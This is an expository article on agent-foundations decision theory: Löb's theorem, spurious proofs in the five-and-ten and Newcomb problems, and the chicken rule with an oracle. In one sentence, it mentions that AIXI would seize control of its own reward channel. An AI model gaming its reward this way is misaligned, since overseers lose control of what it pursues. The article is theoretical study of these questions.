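# Model problems for decision procedures that reason about their own outputs

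## Why reduce self-referential reasoning to a small formal problem

A decision procedure is a program or formula that outputs an action. Some choose by working out what would follow from each available action. This becomes awkward when the world they reason about includes them, because the output they are trying to choose is then one of the facts they reason about. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that treats idealised reasoners mathematically, study this using very small formal problems in which the agent and its world are short programs or logical formulas.

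Suppose a program A has to go left or right. Another program, U, runs A and returns a payoff of 5 if A goes left or 10 if A goes right. A has the source code of both programs. It takes no input and uses no randomness, so its code already determines which way it goes. Its designer wants A to deduce what U returns if it goes left and what U returns if it goes right, then take the action with the higher payoff.

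Suppose the code makes A go left. Then "if A goes right, U returns 10" is true, because its premise is false and in classical logic an "if … then" statement is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion false. "If A goes right, U returns −10" is true for the same reason. The LessWrong entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* gives this example, in which an agent that knows it goes left can validly infer that going right would bring −10. An agent with a hundred actions can't rank them by which of these statements are true, because every such statement is true for the ninety-nine actions it doesn't take.

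A also cannot avoid this problem by running itself to find out what it will output. If A begins by running A, the inner copy does the same, and no copy ever returns an answer. Deduction is more promising because a short proof can establish the output of a long computation without running it, but deduction brings back the problem of false premises.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the same difficulty in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The obvious way to make a good decision is to evaluate what would happen after each action and choose the best. They object that this procedure is incomplete without a definition of "would happen" for a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy. In one version, mutual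 cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent that holds the copy's move fixed finds that defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does, so both defect and each gets 1. But the copies must make the same move, so only (2, 2) and (1, 1) were possible, and the agent relied on comparisons with impossible outcomes. A better method has to account for the logical link between the two programs, and it is unclear how far that link extends. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, and about one that makes the same move only 98% of the time.

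A and U together form a model problem, a simplified formal problem that specifies the agent and the world completely so that people can prove claims about them. Patrick LaVictoire gave one reason for working with such problems in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, whose opening appears in MIRI's *New report* of March 2015. He explained that MIRI's papers keep citing the theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The theorem therefore matters for research on self-modifying agents, especially when the research involves formal verification or when researchers want to "cleanly prove things in model problems".

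A reader of the notes asked why any of this had to work in formal logic before it could work in code, since numerical methods solve particular instances of many problems that are intractable in pure mathematics. LaVictoire replied that researchers study deterministic objects inside formal systems because those cases are easier to analyse, and he compared this to looking under the streetlight before going further into the dark. He did not claim that real systems are formal systems. The hope is that many of the phenomena will survive when randomness, limited computation and other realistic features are added back.

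He had some support for that hope. Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length, and results about cooperation between programs carry over to it when the limit is large enough. Randomness is not an easy escape from false premises. If A let a quantum coin decide its move, every action would have some chance of happening, and no premise would be certainly false. But LaVictoire answered that this turns the agent into a causal reasoner, which defects against its own copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies with separate coins no longer move together, so an agent that learns from its coin flips learns that its own move has no bearing on the other's. Someone who favours the approach picked these examples, and other readers doubted that pure deduction is a fair model of an agent at all. That doubt is easier to assess once there are results to apply it to.

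### Solving it first with unlimited computing power

Model problems of this kind usually ignore limits on computing power, so A may search through far more proofs than a physical computer could check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defends this practice in *Unbounded analysis*. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem if it had unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky argues that someone who cannot state even an unbounded solution is confused about what work the problem requires, and that faster hardware would not remove this confusion.

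His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued correctly that a person was hiding inside it, but also that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess. It lists every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game, and the list is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from the final positions, assuming that each side picks its best continuation, until it has a value for every move available now. Nobody can run this program, and Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov only in 1997, after further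 ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice. But Shannon's program was enough to refute Poe's argument, because it specified what a chess machine has to compute, and practical programs approximate that computation.

Soares and Fallenstein also use chess as a comparison. They say that designing a practical chess program first requires a definition of checkmate and a description of the game in terms of trees and backtracking. Without these, it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut.

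*MIRI's Approach* (2015) turned this into a way of choosing research problems, by asking what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. Its example is a Jupiter-sized computer whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and it says that nobody knows what program to give the computer. By contrast, researchers do know in principle how to get high scores from an indestructible box that poses questions and marks the answers. The program would try every hypothesis about how the box works, up to some level of complexity, discard those that contradict the observations, and act on the rest. Such exercises are meant to find the missing concepts, and the post says explicitly that nobody intends to run the resulting algorithms.

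Program A fails this test at the line that must compute what U would return if A took an action it does not take. We can write the loop over A's actions and the line that returns the best one, but we have no code for the step between them. Yudkowsky describes a programmer in the same position, who writes the chess board display and the input routine, leaves the "move-goodness determining module" until last, and then discovers that the phrase never specified anything. The idea had seemed precise because there was a symbol for the ideal goodness of a move.

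One part of the argument is hard to dispute. Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one, so anyone who lacks a solution for the unlimited computer also lacks one for the real computer. But people can build a system that works without being able to explain why. MIRI acknowledges in its post that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without a formal understanding of probability. Soares and Fallenstein accept that applications have often come before theory, but argue that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. The argument therefore better supports a claim about when confidence in a system is justified than a prediction of how capable machines will be developed.

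Yudkowsky gives another reason, less related to computing power, which is that a complete specification makes it possible to settle arguments. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an agent that maximises a reward signal with unlimited computation. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that the definition meant something else.

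Simplification can also go wrong in standard ways. Since nobody can run the code, some errors go unnoticed that a test would have caught. A simplification can also remove what made the problem hard. Yudkowsky's example is a program that has to decide whether to build a successor. If the program can simulate the successor exactly, the decision is trivial, but the program must then be larger than the successor, so the model no longer addresses how to trust something at least as capable as oneself. In other cases, the difficulty remains as an undefined term in an equation. He suggests that a paper that was too easy to write is a warning sign. For the problem of A and U, the simplification to avoid is separating the agent from the world. Many idealised models do this by letting only observations and actions pass between the two, so the agent can treat the world as a function and evaluate it on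 each action in turn. This would remove the false premises by assuming that U does not contain A. The model can therefore allow ample computing time, but it has to keep the agent's code inside the world.

### Proofs about proofs

For A to reason about its own code, it needs a formal language in which programs and proofs are things one can talk about. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Its vocabulary has 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", addition, multiplication, equality and the ordinary logical words. The axioms are few:

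- 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors.
- x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y).
- x · 0 = 0, and x · Sy = (x · y) + x.
- Induction: if a property expressible in the language holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number.

A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by logic. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 follows from the two axioms for addition, since S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0.

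PA's sentences are only about numbers, but text can be encoded as numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1, the symbol "=" has the code 2, and the codes are used as exponents of successive primes. The string "0=0" then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the string. The same method gives a number to every program and every proof. Running a program and checking a proof line by line are both mechanical computations, and PA can describe any mechanical computation using sentences about numbers. When a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, with a proof that follows the run step by step. "A() = left" is therefore shorthand for a (very long) sentence about numbers.

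Programs can also refer to their own text by constructing it from a template. A program cannot contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would be as long as the program, leaving no room for the rest of it. Let T be this text, with one blank: "Take the string ___. Put a quotation of that string into its blank, and call the result r. Now do something with r." Filling the blank in T with a quotation of T produces a program that takes T, puts a quotation of T into the blank, and obtains r, which is the program's own text. It can then print r, run it, or search for proofs about it.

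The same construction works for sentences, where it is called the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ F(code of ψ). To build ψ, first take the formula with code n, replace its variable with the numeral for n, and let d(n) be the code of the resulting sentence. This operation is mechanical, so d is definable in PA. Now let G(x) be the formula F(d(x)), let g be the code of G, and let ψ be G(g). Then ψ is F(d(g)), and d(g) is the code of G(g), which is ψ. PA proves that d(g) equals the code of ψ, and the equivalence follows.

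Most of the later arguments depend on the difference between ⊢ φ and □φ, which are easy to confuse and which Levine (2026) explains well in *Math for AI Safety*. ⊢ φ is a claim, made from outside the formal system, that PA has a proof of φ. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "some number is the code of a PA proof of φ". Because □φ belongs to PA's own language, it can occur as a line in a PA proof, and an agent that reasons in PA can draw conclusions from it. As the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, □φ contains the code number of φ rather than φ itself.

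A system is sound if it proves only true statements. If PA is sound, as nearly all mathematicians accept, then □φ → φ is true for every φ: whatever has a proof is so. Whether PA itself can prove □φ → φ is a separate matter, and the answer is surprising. It depends on three facts about □, which the chapter labels P1 to P3:

- P1: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
- P2: ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- P3: ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and PA can check by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. P2 holds because writing out a proof of φ → χ, then a proof of φ, then χ as the last line gives a proof of χ, and PA can describe this operation. P3 is P1 carried out inside PA. The details take about a dozen pages, and the chapter leaves them to a textbook by George Boolos. P1 does not give ⊢ φ → □φ, because P1 starts from a proof of φ, and φ → □φ is false when φ is true but has no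 proof.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ. In words, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", which looks like only modest trust in its own proofs, then PA proves φ.

The argument starts from a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". We get ψ by applying the diagonal lemma to the formula F(x), which is "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ".

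1. ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by P2 again.
6. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by P3.
7. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. ⊢ □φ → φ, the hypothesis of the theorem.
9. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ⊢ ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. ⊢ □ψ, from line 10 by P1.
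12. ⊢ φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ. The hypothesis enters only at line 8, and the remaining steps are quick. Line 10 is the odd step. Line 9 is the statement that ψ is equivalent to, so PA has proved ψ, and that proof in turn supplies the premise of line 9.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares this with Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim, such as that there is a Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and so does its premise, so there is a Santa Claus. This shows that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus, which is what S says. So S is true without the supposition, and there is a Santa Claus. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it cannot express "is true" for its own sentences. It can express "is provable", but the step from "φ is provable" to φ is not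 automatic, so line 8 has to assume it.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, which makes the implication trivial. Let φ be ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence "PA is consistent" is ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this sentence, it would also prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

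Consistency is weaker than soundness. Suppose we add □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, to PA as an axiom. If the new system were contradictory, PA alone would prove ¬□⊥, which a consistent PA cannot do. The new system is therefore consistent, even though the added axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in it would never contradict itself but would be wrong about what PA can prove.

PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form ⊢ χ, where χ is the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show ⊢ □χ → χ. To do this, we assume □χ and □(□φ → φ) inside PA and derive □φ. P3 gives □□(□φ → φ), which together with □χ and P2 gives □□φ. Applying P2 to □(□φ → φ) gives □□φ → □φ, and hence □φ.

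Suppose a program searches all PA proofs in order for a proof that the program itself goes left, and goes left as soon as it finds one. The template trick lets it refer to itself. Löb's theorem implies that the search succeeds, although from the code alone it seems equally consistent for the search to run forever. PA can verify from the code that if a proof exists, the program will reach it and go left. With φ as "this program goes left", that is ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem ⊢ φ, so the proof exists and the program finds it and goes left. The same mechanism can work against an agent through a spurious proof, which is a valid proof that an action has a bad consequence, where the claim holds only because the agent does not take that action.

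To study a model problem, researchers generally start by writing the agent and its world as programs and working out what those programs do. They then try to prove that a decision procedure does well across a whole class of such worlds, and look for a world in the class, or just outside it, where it does badly. Finally, they restore the limits on proof length and the uncertainty that the idealisation removed, and ask how much of the result depended on leaving them out.

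## Writing the agent and its world as programs, and how the first attempt fails

Most of this work uses the format of the left-or-right example, which comes from Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent is a function A(), and the world is a function U() that calls it. The task is to write A() so that U() returns the highest value it can, for many different worlds and without knowing in advance which one A() will be in. Slepnev was formalizing Wei Dai's earlier proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs.

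To set up a problem, the designer first writes U(), which need not call A() by name. It can instead contain a differently written program that provably returns the same value as A(), and A() then has to discover the connection by proof. The designer next chooses the formal system in which A() reasons, usually PA, which can trace any halting run of either program. The designer also fixes the order in which A() searches through proofs and the maximum proof length. This limit guarantees that A() halts, because A() only lists and checks proofs and never runs itself. If A() finds nothing useful, it returns a default action.

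A() succeeds if U() returns the largest payoff that any action can produce. We can find that payoff from outside by replacing A(), for each action, with a program that always returns that action, and then running U(). This standard is fair only if U() depends on nothing but the action that A() returns. Slepnev accepted that restriction when a reader raised the point, because a world that inspects A()'s code or counts its processor cycles can penalise any particular A(), so no program does well in every such world.

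### Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching agent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a second box that holds 1,000. A reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Slepnev writes the prediction as one more call to A(). With action 1 for the opaque box alone and action 2 for both boxes, the world is:

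```
def U():
    opaque = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    second = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + second
```

This code is enough to work out what each action pays. Assume A() = 1. Then both tests fail, and U() returns 1,000,000 + 0. Assume A() = 2. Then both tests succeed, and U() returns 0 + 1,000. So PA proves two implications without looking inside A():

- A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000
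- A() = 2 → U() = 1,000

Each assumption fixes the result of both calls, so no action makes this program return 1,001,000 or 0. The familiar argument for taking both boxes depends on those values, because with the prediction held fixed, the comparison is between 1,001,000 and 1,000,000, or between 1,000 and 0.

Slepnev's agent searches all PA proofs up to its length limit for theorems of the form "A() = a → U() = u", then returns the action with the largest u. If PA is sound, the agent returns 1 and gets the million, even though we might expect nonsense theorems about the action it doesn't take, whose premise is false. If it returned 2, it would have to have found a proof of "A() = 2 → U() = u" with u at least 1,000,000, because it has found the short proof that action 1 pays 1,000,000. But then A() = 2 would be true and U() would return 1,000, so PA would have proved something false.

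PA does prove absurd implications about action 2, but only in long proofs. A() halts and returns 1, so PA can trace the run and prove A() ≠ 2, from which "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000" follows. If a proof of that implication were within the length limit, A() would have found it and returned 2. So every such proof is longer than the limit, as expected, because tracing the run means tracing the whole search. A() can't use our argument to predict its own choice. After finding the two short proofs, it would have to rule out further proofs with higher payoffs, which would require establishing that PA is consistent.

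A reader of the post asked why A() should search for proofs when it could substitute each action for the calls to A() in U(), run the result and pick the best. Slepnev agreed that his method adds little for worlds like this one. It helps when the dependence on A() is hidden, as when U() contains a copy of the agent under another name. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses a variant that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and returns the first action for which PA proves that payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, this agent finds no proof that either move yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. It does this without being told where its copy is.

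### Taking 5 when 10 is available

The five-and-ten problem is simpler than Newcomb's. The agent takes either 5 or 10 and receives that amount, so U() returns whatever A() returns. Slepnev's 2010 agent correctly takes the 10. If it took the 5, it would have found a proof that taking 5 pays at least 10, and PA would again have proved a falsehood.

But his rule is an unusual one, because it collects every payoff that PA proves for an action, including payoffs that contradict each other, and goes by the largest. Many programmers would sooner have the agent prove one payoff for each action and compare the two. Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Decision Theory*, give an agent of this kind:

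```
def A():
    search all proofs up to length N for theorems of the form
        "A()=5 → U()=x, and A()=10 → U()=y", with x, y in {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    else: return 10
```

The agent takes the 5 only if it can prove that the 5 pays more, and otherwise takes the 10 by default. If N is large enough, it returns 5, although we expect it to return 10 because the 5 pays less.

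Let φ be the sentence "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=0", which has the form the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0. We ignore the limit N for now, since Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length.

1. Suppose φ has a proof. Then the agent finds it, sees that 5 > 0, and returns 5.
2. U() then returns 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of φ is true as well.
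4. Lines 1 to 3 use only the code of A() and U(), so PA can carry them out: ⊢ □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ φ.
6. So the proof exists, the agent finds it, and it takes the 5.

The proof of φ is a spurious proof. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the agent's rule is equivalent to the much cruder rule "take the 5 if you can prove that you will take the 5". PA proves that taking the 10 pays 10, so φ can hold only if the agent doesn't take the 10. Conversely, if the agent takes the 5, φ holds. φ is therefore provably equivalent to "A() = 5". The agent works like the program that goes left if it finds a proof that it goes left, except that the agent's actions have monetary payoffs.

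φ is true, although people often object that the agent must have proved something false, since taking the 10 would obviously not have paid 0. φ is a pair of classical "if … then" statements, and the second is true because its premise is false. PA proves both "A()=10 → U()=10" and "A()=10 → U()=0", although one reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suspected that the agent had overlooked the fact that the 10 pays 10. Together, the two implications imply only that A() ≠ 10, which is also true. The error is in the agent's design, which uses these implications as forecasts of what each action would bring.

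Checking the agent's beliefs for accuracy would not have exposed this error. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that relies on a module for judging how likely statements are. The module is 99% confident that taking action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that taking action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are true, so the module would score well on accuracy.

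### Which agents take the 5, and what the search order does

The derivation depends on line 1, where PA must prove that the agent takes the 5 if φ has any proof. This is easy for Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which takes the 5 if it finds any theorem with x > y, whatever else it has found. The order of its search therefore doesn't matter, and neither does the fact that the natural theorem, with x = 5 and y = 10, has a very short proof. The agent finds that theorem too, but has no instruction to act on it. Demski confirmed in a reply to a reader that reversing the code would reverse the result. An agent that looks for a proof that the 10 pays more, and takes the 5 by default, takes the 10.

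Line 1 fails for an agent that treats the two actions alike and acts on the first comparison it proves, in either direction. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* explains that φ may be provable but have no effect, because a proof favouring the 10 may come earlier and end the search. To rule this out in general, PA would have to prove that it doesn't prove conflicting comparisons, and it can't prove its own consistency. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, also distinguishes between a proof existing and the agent finding it. He notes that if the first always implied the second, the same reasoning with the actions swapped would prove that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

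He then describes an agent for which the step is legitimate. The agent has a provability oracle, an imagined device that correctly determines whether a given sentence is provable. For each action a, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and uses the oracle to find the first payoff u for which "A() = a → U() = u" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest payoff found this way.

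Each action ends up with either its true payoff or the first payoff on its list. To see why, suppose the agent keeps some payoff other than the true one. The true payoff is provable as well (Benson-Tilsen assumes a world transparent enough for this), and the two together imply that the agent doesn't take the action. Every payoff is then provable for that action, including the first on the list, and this is the one the agent keeps. So what the agent does depends only on the true payoffs, the first entries and the rule for ties. Applied to the five-and-ten problem, his theorem gives these results:

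| First payoff tested for taking 5 | First payoff tested for taking 10 | Ties go to | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | either | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | either | 10 |

In the top row, the agent keeps 5 as the value of taking the 5, because that is both the true payoff and the first entry. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ 10. Then it also proves "A()=10 → U()=0", so the agent keeps 0 as the value of taking the 10 and takes the 5 instead. So if A() ≠ 10 is provable, it is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the 5.

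In the third row, Löb's theorem yields a proof that the agent doesn't take the 5, so the agent keeps 0 for that action and takes the 10. This is the right choice, but it rests on a spurious proof. In the bottom row, the agent takes the 10 however it breaks ties. If it took the 5, PA, being sound, would prove only the true payoff of 5 for that action. The agent would keep 10 for the other action and take the 10, contradicting the assumption. However, it compares the real payoffs only if ties go to the 5. If they go to the 10, Löb's theorem again yields a proof that the agent doesn't take the 5, so the agent keeps 10 for both actions and the tie rule picks the 10.

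Checking the best payoff first therefore protects an agent, but only when the agent evaluates itself. Soares and Fallenstein give their best-first procedure a different program to evaluate, one that always returns Low, in a world where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure tests Med before High, it names Med as the best action. This failure doesn't require a Löbian argument, because a proof in PA can follow the program's computation step by step to its output.

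### Would a sensible search find the good proof first?

For the agent that acts on the first comparison it proves, searching short proofs first works in the plain five-and-ten problem, since the natural proof takes a few lines. But the natural proof has to cover the code of U(), while a spurious proof can leave out whatever U() does after an action that the agent doesn't take. If we insert a long computation before the line that returns 10, leaving the payoff unchanged, the natural proof grows and a spurious one stays about the same length. In a complicated enough world, the shortest proof may well be the spurious one. This makes the danger plausible, but it doesn't by itself show that a spurious proof exists for an agent that stops at the first proof, because the gap in line 1 is still there.

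*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has a case with a full argument. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that when one of two opposed implications has a much shorter proof, it gives the real consequence of the action. In the counterexample, action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof of length at most n that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, we would say that taking action 1 would bring 10. Yet PA has a short proof of "A()=1 → U()=0":

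1. Assume A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0.
2. Since U() ≠ 0, PA is consistent.
3. Since A() = 1, the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10". PA can also trace the successful search, so it proves A() = 1, and hence U() = 10.
4. PA therefore proves the assumption in line 1. Adding a sentence that PA already proves can't make a consistent PA inconsistent, so PA with the assumption added is consistent.
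5. So PA with the assumption added proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system does that.
6. The assumption therefore contradicts PA, which means that PA proves "A()=1 → U()=0".

The length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of n, while every proof of "A()=1 → U()=10" is longer than n. If a shorter one existed, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would then prove both U() = 10 and U() = 0. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA does eventually prove "A()=1 → U()=10", because a trace of the run shows that the agent returns 2, but this makes the premise false and the implication worthless. This world is contrived, since no program can test whether PA is consistent. Still, it rules out "trust the shorter proof" as a general account of what an action would lead to.

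### Is the agent rigged?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* presents the gap in line 1 as a dilemma. If the agent acts on whichever comparison it proves first, the Löbian argument fails. If it searches only for φ, the argument works, but the agent has been built so that it can never take more than 5, so the result is unsurprising. A commenter replied that the problem is a test of what an agent's reasoning could look like in the case where it takes the 5, rather than a problem about one algorithm, and that researchers usually have to break an algorithm on purpose before they can run the test.

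I think the objection is partly right. Demski and Garrabrant's agent does lean towards the 5, as they acknowledge, because only a proof in favour of the 5 can move it from its default. Slepnev's 2010 agent and the best-first agent both take the 10, though, so proof-based agents don't in general take the 5. Neither half of the dilemma applies to Benson-Tilsen's agent, which uses one rule for both actions and has an oracle that ensures it doesn't miss proofs that exist. It takes the 5 because of the order of its questions or the way it breaks ties, and neither looks like a decision about money. Demski made a similar point in his reply to the reader. Every search has to go in some order, and people who build theorem provers think of the proofs as existing before the search reaches them. They don't usually ask whether the order affects which theorems are true.

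### A malicious proof searcher

An agent might also leave the proof search to another program and only check the result. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows that checking doesn't protect the agent from spurious proofs. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this problem for UDT, and he wrote the example after others asked for a formal version.

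The agent now receives a proof P as input. If P is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works on the problem in its own way. The obvious way to write this has P prove something about A(P), but a proof can't be long enough to contain a statement that quotes the whole proof. So Slepnev introduces a program Q that produces the proof, and lets the statements mention Q() instead:

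```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1: return 5
    else: return 10

def A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
        "A(Q())=a → U()=u, and A(Q())≠a → U()≤u": return a
    else: choose by some other method
```

Any action other than 1 gives a utility of 10. Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5", which has the form A accepts and recommends action 1. Q searches all proofs in order and returns the first proof of X it finds. The template trick allows X to mention Q even though Q searches for a proof of X.

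Suppose X has a proof. Q finds it and passes it to A, which verifies it and returns 1. U() then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. PA can prove all this from the three programs, so PA proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and A gets 5 when it could have got 10.

The objection about search order doesn't apply here, because Q ignores every proof except a proof of X and so is certain to find one if X is provable. Only Q is rigged. A would accept a valid proof in favour of any action, and everything Q gives it is valid. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent can't rely on just any source of correct mathematical arguments, because correct arguments can lead it to arbitrary actions.

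He was more troubled that someone might build a searcher like Q by accident. To save time, a designer might have the search look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, which seems harmless. But if U() does a long computation before it returns 10, the search can find the spurious proof for action 1 well before the natural proof for the alternative. Slepnev also considers a version where the long computation returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the right choice, but the agent may choose it because of the same spurious proof, so the good result wouldn't be evidence that its reasoning was sound.

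## Blocking spurious proofs with a rule and an oracle

In most of the spurious proofs so far, PA proves that the agent won't take some action, which makes every payoff for that action provable, and the agent settles on a bad action. Vladimir Nesov proposed blocking this with the chicken rule, under which an agent that can prove it will not take an action takes that action at once. By April 2011 he had an explicit version, "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December, Slepnev (2011) combined the rule with a provability oracle in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He called the rule playing chicken with the universe, presumably after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

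The agent reasons in a formal system S, for example PA, and has a finite list of actions:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest payoff found
```

Slepnev starts from a halting oracle, an imagined device that correctly determines whether a given program ever halts. The oracle can also determine whether S proves a given sentence, because we can write a program that lists all proofs in S and halts only if it finds a proof of that sentence. The world program U() may call the oracle too, since it has to run A().

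### Two lemmas on Newcomb's problem

Take the earlier program for Newcomb's problem, in which action 1 takes the opaque box alone and action 2 takes both boxes.

Lemma 1: S proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". As before, the code of U() is enough for both proofs.

Lemma 2: if S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

1. Suppose S also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 42".
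2. By Lemma 1, S then proves that A() = 1 would make U() both 42 and 1,000,000. So S proves A() ≠ 1.
3. The chicken rule now applies to at least one action. The agent returns the first action a on its list for which S proves A() ≠ a.
4. A() = a is therefore true, although S has proved A() ≠ a. So S isn't sound.

The same argument works for any wrong payoff and for action 2. If S is sound, the agent finishes the first loop without returning anything, finds the two correct payoffs, and takes the opaque box with its million. The order in which it looks for payoffs no longer matters, because it can find only one for each action.

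The rule protects the agent even though it never fires. In the five-and-ten problem, applying Löb's theorem required PA to prove that the spurious comparison is true if it is provable. With the rule in place, a proof that taking the 10 pays 0 leads to a proof that the agent doesn't take the 10. If the agent checks that action first, it then takes the 10, which makes the comparison false, so the premise needed for Löb's theorem is missing.

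### What the oracle and the assumptions do

Slepnev's 2010 agent needed a limit on proof length, and Slepnev disliked having a constant in the code that nobody could derive from the world program. Without the limit, an ordinary program would search forever for a proof of A() ≠ 1 that doesn't exist. The oracle lets the agent learn that there is no such proof and continue.

The oracle also prevents S from proving what the agent will choose. PA can prove every step of the 2010 agent's run, but S can't do the same for a run with an oracle. When the oracle answers that a sentence is provable, S can prove that the answer is correct, because the proof can be checked. But if S proved that A() ≠ 1 is not provable, it would also prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent S proves every sentence. So the agent's action is determined, but S can't prove which action it is. S can't prove Lemma 2 either,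 since an inconsistent S would prove every payoff.

Slepnev's proof first concluded that S would be inconsistent, and he changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. A system that is unsound but consistent can cost the agent 999,000. Let S be PA with the false axiom □⊥, which says that PA is inconsistent. S is consistent, as we saw, but it proves its own inconsistency, and therefore proves that every sentence, including A() ≠ 1, has a proof in S. If the agent checks action 1 first, S proves that the rule fires there and that A() = 1, so S proves A() ≠ 2. But because S is consistent, it has no proof of A() ≠ 1. The real agent passes over action 1, finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and so takes both boxes for 1,000. The rule doesn't depend on payoffs, so in another world it could make the agent take the worst action on its list.

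Because the list of actions is finite, the first loop can end and there is a highest payoff. Lemma 1 follows from the remaining assumption, that the code of U() determines each action's payoff. Without the correct theorem, a spurious one would have nothing to contradict, and the agent might find no payoff for some action and give up. A reader suggested counting such an action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the agent optimal in worlds with such actions, which often come from games between players in different positions.

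### Agents as formulas of arithmetic

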